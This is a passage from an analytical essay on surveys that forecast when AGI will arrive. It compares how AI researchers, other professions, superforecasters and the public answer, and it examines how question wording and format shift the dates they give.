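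A newer survey that includes philosophers has the same problem. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people early that year, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They mainly asked when "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist, how many there would be and how society would treat them. One question concerned AGI, but it asked whether digital minds would arrive first. The survey's dates are therefore forecasts of machine consciousness, from people recruited largely through networks interested in the subject.

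### Which conference people attend

The conference a researcher attends may predict their forecast better than their job does. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018 for the survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Two were the general meetings ICML and IJCAI. The third, HLAI, was a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. Of those who completed the survey, 119 came from ICML or IJCAI and 45 from HLAI.

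Like Müller and Bostrom, they avoided the term AGI. They asked when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They asked about 90% and 99% twice, once for many specialised systems working together and once for a single "broadly capable" system. For specialised systems, the median forecast was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

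To separate the influence of the conference from other differences, they fitted a regression to the number of years, M, at which each person put the chance at 50%:

log M = constant + role + region + conference + gender + error

For a broadly capable system doing 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was −0.774. Because the model uses logarithms, this multiplies the forecast by e^−0.774, or 0.46. If an ICML attendee expected such a system in 50 years, the model would predict 23 years for an HLAI attendee with the same kind of job, region and gender. Across the five scenarios, HLAI attendees' forecasts were 31% to 54% shorter. The evidence is weakest for the 50% threshold, where a gap that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time.

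Job made much less difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives and founders, and found that no role's dates differed significantly at the usual 5% level. They had only 157 experts across the six roles, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But conference, job, region and gender together explained only about 6% to 16% of the variation in dates.

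People who already expect human-level AI soon have more reason to attend a conference about it, so the HLAI result doesn't by itself show that a specialism changes people's forecasts. It is also unclear which attendees were more willing to respond, because the paper reports completion rates of 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for the other two conferences, but its counts give about 38% and 42%.

### Experts and the public

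For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's definition in an early 2017 survey of three new groups: authors from two AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of The Conversation, a news and commentary website. He also asked everyone which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Mean number of occupations at risk |
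|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| News readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The four-year gap between the AI and robotics experts' medians means little, because respondents chose from a short list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians in between. The 90% years for both groups are even less reliable, because the last date on the list was 2100 and the only later options were "after 2100" and "never".

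The 22-year gap between the estimates of AI authors and news readers is harder to dismiss, especially as the readers also thought more occupations were at risk. But these readers were not a random sample of the public. They found the survey through an article that described an AI beating top poker players and then discussed the automation of jobs. Someone who reads that article to the end and then volunteers for a survey may be more impressed by AI than the average person, at least temporarily.

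Walsh's results also show how much the estimate depends on which experts an organiser picks. Both surveys used the same definition, but the median for Walsh's AI authors was 21 years later than the combined median for Müller and Bostrom's experts, while the median for his news readers was one year earlier. A headline could call both expert groups "AI experts", yet their medians differed by about as much as those of Walsh's AI authors and news readers. The four years between the surveys and Walsh's menu of dates may have contributed to the difference between the expert groups.

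GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, which avoided the problem of drawing volunteers from a single news article. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. When the researchers combined all respondents' probability curves using the 2016 ESPAI team's method, the resulting forecast reached 50% in 2026, eight years after the survey.

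They compared the public's estimates with those from ESPAI, which used a much stricter definition, but doubted that the definition explained the gap, partly because an earlier pilot had also produced early dates. But the pilot asked about AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also much less demanding than ESPAI's milestone. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, with its median of 2060, is a closer match, but its definition was still stricter than the public survey's. It required machines to beat the median person paid to do each task, whereas the public was asked about machines that beat the median human, who can't do specialized work such as flying a plane or removing an appendix.

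Among the 2,000 Americans were 195 with degrees in computer science or engineering, who answered the same question at the same time as everyone else. Their forecasts were somewhat later:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2028 | 2038 | 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, computing or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Median, no such degree | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Mean, computing or engineering degree | 48% | 67% | 69% |
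| Mean, no such degree | 55% | 71% | 81% |

The difference is mostly in the forecasts for later dates. People with technical degrees were nearly as likely as others to expect rapid progress, but they gave a higher probability to it not happening within fifty years. Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between the means for 2068. Answers between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation much above 50 points, so with groups of this size the standard error of the gap is at most about 4 points, ignoring any survey weights. The technical group's dates were still far closer to the public's than to those of published researchers. But most people with computing degrees don't become AI researchers, and many of the 195 may never have studied AI.

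The public sometimes expects AI milestones at the same time as experts, or later. Caviola and Saad mention a separate survey in which AI researchers and the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which there was an even chance of AI with subjective experience. By 2026, the public's forecast was later than the experts' on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, with experts expecting AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks and the public expecting 3-hour tasks, so the two groups differed mainly in how fast they expected AI to improve after that.

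That milestone is much narrower than AGI, and members of the public may know little about software tasks. But the public also expected AI to be less important overall. On a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040 and the public expected 7.25. The reversal may have happened because experts raised their expectations faster than the public did after 2018, or because the questions were different. Either way, adding a fixed number of years to the public's forecasts would not reproduce the experts' forecasts.

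### Differences inside one profession

Some of the largest gaps are between people who do the same job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of ESPAI, which surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

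The 2016 team also ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's median, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and question format. The coefficient for a North American degree, relative to an Asian one, was 1.05, which means a wait nearly three times as long. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates, so the gap doesn't come from one region having more junior or less cited researchers.

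The gap between Asian and North American respondents was largest for the broadest milestones, so general optimism about machines doesn't explain it. The two groups almost agreed about when AI could drive a truck, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. They were about ten years apart on surgeons and on retail salespeople, and 64 years apart on the full automation of labour.

Later ESPAI rounds found the regional difference again, but the 2019 survey supports it less strongly than it first appears to. *Forecasting AI Progress* says that researchers with Asian first degrees gave timelines 49% shorter than those with North American ones. That figure seems to come from reading a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage, and the correct conversion is about 38%. The paper's text also says that the difference was no longer significant once the model included question format and respondents' work background, but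 its table still marks the coefficient as significant. The researchers ask anyone citing these results to add that none remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against false positives from testing many variables at once.

The 2018 conference survey shows the opposite pattern. In all five of its scenarios, the model of Gruetzemacher and colleagues predicts forecasts at least 50% longer for people living in Asia than for people living in North America, though the paper doesn't test that difference. The two findings may be compatible. A researcher who graduated in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian in ESPAI and North American in the conference survey. If researchers like that expect AGI early, they shorten the Asian timeline in one study and the North American timeline in the other. The samples are also small enough that one of the patterns could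 be due to chance.

Nobody has established why region matters, but it complicates every comparison between professions. Müller and Bostrom surveyed a Greek association and a heavily American list of most cited authors, so the two groups differed by country as well as by eminence. Of The Conversation's readers, 36% were in Australia. Philosophers might appear more cautious than machine learning researchers in a survey only because fewer of the philosophers had studied in Asia.

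## Superforecasters and domain experts compared

Surveys select AI authors, philosophers and engineers for their work, but superforecasters for their forecasting accuracy. According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The others earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

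### The argument over superforecasters

Superforecasters stayed ahead for several years, which is good evidence of skill. Some people finish in the top 2% of any tournament through luck, but a group of lucky guessers would be close to average the following year. Few AI researchers have a comparable track record, good or bad, because hardly anyone has scored their forecasts.

Superforecasters also have fewer reasons to want a particular answer. They didn't choose their field because they expected AGI, and they have no AI company to finance. Hadshar adds in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts.

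But Hadshar also finds little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike those of the past, and forecasting AGI involves all three. Geopolitical questions often have a base rate. To forecast whether a president will lose office this year, for example, a forecaster can start with how often presidents lose office in a given year. The result arrives within months, and the forecaster learns from it. AGI has no base rate, so a forecaster has to choose a comparison, such as earlier general-purpose technologies or earlier failed predictions about AI, and each comparison suggests a different date. Forecasters also haven't had much practice making forty-year forecasts that were later scored.

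Which group to trust depends partly on why domain experts go wrong. Superforecasters should do better if the experts are mostly too confident in a story they have often repeated. But if the hard part is judging whether current methods can keep improving, skill with probabilities won't make up for not knowing the methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little support to either view.

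### The 2022 tournament

Those 38 questions came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good explanations.

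Accuracy about 2060 is hard to reward with prizes due in 2022, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best strategy should be to think carefully too. But the method could also reward people for guessing the conventional view.

The main timeline question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. This is a much lower bar than HLMI, since such a system might still be unable to do most jobs.

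| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which a system meets the four conditions | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Follow-up survey: chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Follow-up survey: chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

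The superforecasters' median date for the four-condition system was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median. Machine learning researchers in the 2022 ESPAI round also gave a median of 2060, but for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a harder standard, so the superforecasters were more cautious than the matching dates suggest. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. ESPAI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while XPT forecasters counted wars, economic slumps and catastrophes among their reasons for later dates.

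Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the 14-year gap. Only nine of the two dozen experts who gave a date specialised in AI, and the median was 2046 whether or not the others were included. A specialist in nuclear weapons presumably knew little more about machine learning than a superforecaster did. The experts shared an interest in catastrophic risk, a field in which many people were already worried about AGI.

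The second question was about whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. Linear interpolation between the answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance of this by about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for all experts. Both groups therefore expected Bostrom's agreement to come later than a system that met the four conditions. Only five AI specialists answered this question, so a different five could easily have given 3% or 15% for 2030 instead of 9%.

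Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey, this time without prizes or teamwork. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation brought about by AI. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. The superforecasters who answered the follow-up had given a median of 2060 for the four-condition system, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2070. Changing the milestone therefore lowered their probability by at least 37 points, while the gap between them and the experts was 12 points.

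The format of the question also affected the size of the gap. The follow-up asked participants whether they agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, and 61% of experts and 38% of superforecasters did, a gap of 23 points. But only 36% of experts and 26% of superforecasters had given AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, a gap of 10 points.

Some of the answers contradicted each other. The follow-up defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. AI specialists gave this a median 15% chance by 2070, but gave the same growth only a 5% chance by 2100. Superforecasters' medians were 3.8% and 3%. The chance of an event by 2100 can't be lower than its chance by 2070, so consistent answers could not have produced these medians. Perhaps people didn't notice that the questions described the same event, since only one of them mentioned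 AI.

Superforecasters also appeared cautious when their forecasts were used in Cotra's biological anchors model. The model originally gave about a 46% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050. When the institute replaced some of the inputs with superforecasters' forecasts, the figure fell to about 20%. This result only partly reflects the superforecasters' views, because the rest of the model was still Cotra's.

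Four months of debate brought superforecasters' estimates closer to one another but not to those of the experts. The standard deviation of the dates superforecasters gave for the four-condition system fell by 38%, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42% and the AI specialists' tripled.

There are so few AI specialists that one changed forecast can triple their standard deviation. Suppose five people give probabilities of 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 50%. If the lowest drops to 20% and the others stay the same, the standard deviation triples and the median stays at 45%. The superforecasters' convergence involved about thirty people, so it is more likely to be real, though reciprocal scoring may have given them a reason to move towards each other.

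Team members who expected AI to arrive early pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. Those who expected it late doubted that scaling would continue, and thought that training data might run out or that the final steps would be the hardest. Both sides also cited war, since it might start an AI arms race or slow AI development. No evidence available in 2022 could settle these questions, and Hadshar reports that superforecasters and domain experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

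### A pilot on automated research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI would greatly speed up AI research, which is one step in the argument for early AGI. They wanted to find where the two groups disagreed.

The measure of progress was "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Suppose it had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

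The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The pilot then asked both groups for their estimates if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

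The experts' figures are medians from eight people, so they don't have to fit together as one person's probabilities should. Taken literally, the rise from 20% to 20.5% would mean that month-long research ability made almost no difference to the chance of acceleration, which would be odd. METR also warns that some of the results are fragile.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Telling them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Experts generally thought such an acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters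 were split on whether it implied AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes.

This suggests that the groups may agree more about AI's abilities than about its effects on the world, although the sample was tiny and unusual. METR invited experts for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. They had more in common with Cotra or the AI Futures Project than with a typical author at a machine learning conference.

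### How LEAP chooses its experts

LEAP is large enough to compare professions as well as superforecasters and experts. Murphy and colleagues looked for the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, which is a test of prominence, not of accuracy. They drew them from four communities:

| Community | Main ways of finding people | Respondents in Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors; authors of the best-rated papers at leading conferences | 63 |
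| Industry professionals | Contributors to frontier models; staff of well-funded AI companies | 57 |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology; a standing panel of US economists; conferences on the economics of AI | 60 |
| Policy researchers | Staff of think tanks and other institutions prominent in AI policy | 97 |

The survey's organizers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. The respondent counts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports on the survey of August and September 2025. In addition, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

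Think-tank staff made up 35% of the experts in that wave, but Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that each community counts for a quarter. Before their other adjustments, this gives a computer scientist about one and a half times the weight of a policy researcher. Economists and policy researchers, most of whom don't build AI, together account for half the weight in a LEAP "expert" forecast, whereas everyone surveyed in ESPAI had published at an AI venue.

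Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. Despite the lower pay, superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on a survey in the first three waves, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

### Comparing the four professions

Murphy and colleagues compared the four communities on all 68 forecasts from those waves in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Comparing each of the six pairs of communities on every forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons are not independent, since the same people answered all the questions and many forecasts were for the same quantity at different dates.

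This is the most direct test so far of whether a person's discipline affects their view of AI's future, and it found little effect. The data did not clearly show economists' reputed scepticism about AI or the industry's reputed optimism. On the question about Millennium Prize problems, the institute found that all four communities gave similar forecasts, even though the most optimistic and most pessimistic quarters of experts were 51 points apart.

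The test could still have missed moderate differences, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparing subgroups reduces statistical power. With about 60 people in each group, a standard test will miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time. On the Millennium Prize question, a difference of that size would be roughly ten percentage points.

The communities also overlap. Murphy and colleagues classify people by their current job, so a professor who moves to an AI company becomes an industry professional. Among panellists with citation data, the median industry member has 9,100 citations and the median computer scientist has 7,100, so many of the industry members are evidently researchers too. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The result therefore doesn't show that the staff of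 frontier companies, let alone their chief executives, think like everyone else.

None of the 68 forecasts was for the date of AGI. The institute asked for that date in a later wave, but its headline figures combine the four professions' answers. Professions that agree about self-driving taxis in 2030 could still disagree about AGI in 2050. Similarly, Asian and North American graduates in the 2016 ESPAI agreed about trucks but not about the full automation of labour.

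### Superforecasters become the faster group

In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69% of 68 forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The biggest differences often concerned adoption. The median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of sales from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

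The panel also considered a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. Superforecasters gave an average of 14%, experts 23% and the public 26%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are predictions of what share of panellists will choose that scenario, not estimates of its probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same pattern in Wave 4, from late 2025. The groups usually agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to predict more progress. In one question, respondents forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The public's median was the end of 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033.

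In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates for AGI than experts did. According to AIMultiple, a technology research site, the respondents were 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The benchmark was human performance in 2025, and a majority of the panel would decide whether a system qualified.

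| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not in the summary |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not in the summary |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100. The three-year difference between experts and superforecasters is small compared with that 26-year range, and it may be due to chance because there were only 52 superforecasters.

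The forecasts for software tasks show more clearly how the groups differed on the pace of future progress. When the survey opened, the best AI could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, that length would have to double about every seven months. To then reach eight hours by the end of 2030, it would have to double only every three years or so. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling every 20 months after 2026, and the public's imply one every eight years. These figures are rough, but all three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, with the superforecasters expecting the mildest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed, and the model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

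Between the XPT in 2022 and the 2026 study, the experts' median moved from 2046 to 2050 and the superforecasters' from 2060 to 2047, so the superforecasters' date is now the earlier one. Some of this reversal could come from a change in who counted as an expert. The XPT's experts were specialists in AI and catastrophic risk, while the 2026 panel gave equal weight to computer science, industry, economics and policy. The 2026 milestone is also stricter, which on its own might have been expected to make both groups' dates later. There is some evidence that superforecasters are also better at changing their minds, since they raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by about twice as much as experts did between the summer of 2025 and Wave 8.

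Superforecasters are not reliably more cautious than experts, so adjusting their timelines by a fixed number of years won't correct for the difference. They may still be more cautious about AI's consequences. In Wave 8 they gave earlier dates than experts for what AI would be able to do, but expected it to have slightly less impact on society by 2040 (7.89 against 8.06 on the scale where 8 is a technology of the century). This fits METR's pilot, where the groups nearly agreed about faster research but not about its effects.

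Two later waves did not update the AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which ended in July 2026 and covered health, wealth and life satisfaction. Wave 9, in May and June, covered harm. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, higher than the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. That threshold is far below the disasters in METR's pilot, so superforecasters may expect serious accidents from AI while still doubting that it will transform the world.

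## Experiments on question wording

Superforecasters and AI researchers differ in many ways, so a gap between their forecasts has many possible causes. A wording experiment removes most of them by randomly dividing one set of people into groups and giving each group a different version of a question. The groups then differ in age, nationality and optimism only by chance, which matters less as the groups get larger. If the groups have hundreds of people each and their answers are decades apart, something in the questionnaire is almost certainly the cause.

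Grace and colleagues built experiments of this kind into ESPAI. They varied both the milestone and the way of asking for a date.

### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without help, to a higher standard than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when it would be possible, whatever the job, to build machines that outperform people at it and cost less. The definitions sound similar, but the 2023 medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years.

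If anything, FAOL should have the earlier date. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do the whole job, and the same goes for every other occupation. The organisers' definition of FAOL even refers to an occupation as "the task". HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. FAOL also looks slightly easier to reach, since its definition requires only that the machines "could be built".

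| ESPAI round | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they don't know what accounts for it. Random assignment shows that the questionnaire caused the gap but not which part of the questionnaire did, because the two groups' versions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI group read the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL group answered a series of questions about particular jobs first.

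The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL estimates. The merged HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between them puts it at about 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve is only at 10%. If disruption explained the whole gap, respondents must have thought that a war or a collapse would block about two-thirds of the futures in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived by 2037, and hardly anyone is that pessimistic about the next fourteen years.

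Another explanation is that people don't think of a job as a bundle of tasks. One LEAP report author, replying to a critic online, called the equivalence of tasks and occupations "reasonably disputed". A job also involves deciding what to do next, noticing when something has gone wrong and dealing with problems the job description doesn't cover. Strictly, those are tasks too, and HLMI covers every task. But elsewhere in the survey the organisers used "task" for things as small as folding laundry. If respondents had that sense of the word in mind, they were forecasting something easier than HLMI, and 2047 is too early for the milestone as defined.

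Some respondents may have read FAOL as Sarma and colleagues do, as a forecast of economic deployment, although both groups saw an instruction to ignore adoption. But the gap between the two curves fits this explanation poorly. If respondents had simply added twenty years for businesses to adopt the technology, every point on the curve would be twenty years later. Instead, the gap is ten years at the 10% point and 69 years at the 50% point. Adoption could produce that pattern only if the delays respondents imagined varied enormously, with some lasting about a century.

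The questions about jobs look more promising. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a specific job that is hard to automate, such as running a nursery school, is likely to give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

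The survey's history supports this only in part. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts for FAOL and three of the four jobs moved later, while the HLMI forecast moved a year earlier. In 2023, the forecasts for all four jobs moved earlier, and the FAOL forecast moved 48 years earlier. In both intervals, the FAOL forecast seems to follow the job forecasts. But from 2016 to 2023 overall, the forecasts for the same three jobs moved later, while the FAOL forecast moved 20 years earlier.

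A different experiment in the 2023 survey gives some indirect support. The organisers asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely this was to happen through a human failure to control AI, and the median was 10%, according to AI Impacts. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, even though the question covered fewer cases. Thinking about a specific hard job could similarly make full automation feel further off.

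The organisers could easily test whether the questions about jobs push the median later by giving a third group the FAOL question without them. If the median fell to near 2047, the questions about jobs were causing the later date. If it stayed near 2116, people do think of occupations and tasks as different things.

The gap matters because most people who quote ESPAI quote only the HLMI date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), by the survey's organisers at AI Impacts, describes that year's HLMI figure as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers. A later reanalysis published by AI Impacts combines the two sets. Pooling them must give a date later than 2047, because in that year the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is well below it. How much later depends on the weight given to each group. An analyst who considers the two questions equivalent has no good reason to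 use only the one with the earlier answer.

The trend in these forecasts is unreliable, like their level, because it can depend on which question researchers are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, while the wait for FAOL grew from 120 years to 142, suggesting growing optimism on the first question and growing pessimism on the second. Between 2022 and 2023, both waits fell by about 35%, to 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL.

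Definitions are much harder to compare when respondents are not randomly assigned to them. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked newly contacted researchers when machines would do "almost all" economically relevant tasks, and the median was 2060. It also repeated the 2016 ESPAI's stricter question, about every task, to people who had answered that survey. The 49 people whose answers could be matched gave a median of 2076. Those 49 had not been unusual in 2016, when their median was 2062 and the whole sample's, calculated in the same way, was 2058. The stricter definition may explain the 16-year gap between the two 2019 medians, but the two groups were different people, the second group was small, and the paper found that its shift since 2016 was not statistically significant.

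### Naming a year or naming a probability

In the fixed-years format, the organiser names dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and respondents give the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each. In the fixed-probabilities format, the organiser names chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents say how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. In 2025, a hypothetical forecaster whose median is 2045 would answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

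In practice, respondents' estimates vary with the question format. Each ESPAI participant got one format for the whole survey, and in 2023 the fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. A team that had used only one format would have published either 2057 or 2040 as the opinion of AI researchers. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

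The 2019 survey found the same thing with a different definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. In a regression that included people's backgrounds as well as features of the survey, the researchers single out format as the only significant predictor of the dates. The effect may be somewhat smaller than 57%. If this figure, like the paper's regional one, is a logarithmic coefficient misread as a percentage, the correct conversion is

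1 − e^(−0.57) = 0.43

or 43% shorter. A forecast of 50 years in one format would then correspond to 28 years in the other, compared with about 22 if the published figure is right. ESPAI's halving lies between the two.

It isn't clear why this happens, but people may treat the numbers in a question as hints. Someone with no firm view who sees 10, 20 and 50 years might guess that the organisers consider this the sensible range, and hesitate to give the nearest date a high probability. Someone who has to supply the year has no such list, and "twenty years" comes to mind easily. Most respondents probably haven't worked out a probability for each date before the survey, so they base their answers on what the question gives them.

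Grace and colleagues handle the inconsistency by averaging all respondents' curves into a merged forecast, whichever format produced them. Roughly half the respondents used each format, so the merged median of 24 years falls between 17 and 34. This is a reasonable compromise, but there is no reason an even split must be correct. If the organisers had given the fixed-years format to three-quarters of the sample, the merged median would have been later even though respondents' views were the same.

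Some findings hold despite this effect. Even the 2023 respondents who answered in the format that yields later dates expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also checked the change using only fixed-probabilities answers and found that it was far larger than chance would explain. This kind of comparison is easy when a survey keeps the same questions.

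Comparisons between surveys are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities in their 2012–13 poll, so their combined median of 2040 would probably have been later if they had mixed the formats as ESPAI does. GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans used only fixed years, which tend to produce later dates. The public still gave very early dates, so the difference in format probably made the gap between the public and the researchers look smaller than it was.

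Small probabilities can be even more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When people were asked for odds of "1 in X" and shown some familiar risks, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard considered this a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from ordinary question wording. If so, it should have little effect on median years, but it could still affect the early end of a timeline. The superforecasters who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 in the 2022 tournament might have answered very differently if asked for odds.

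### "Never" and "if it happens"

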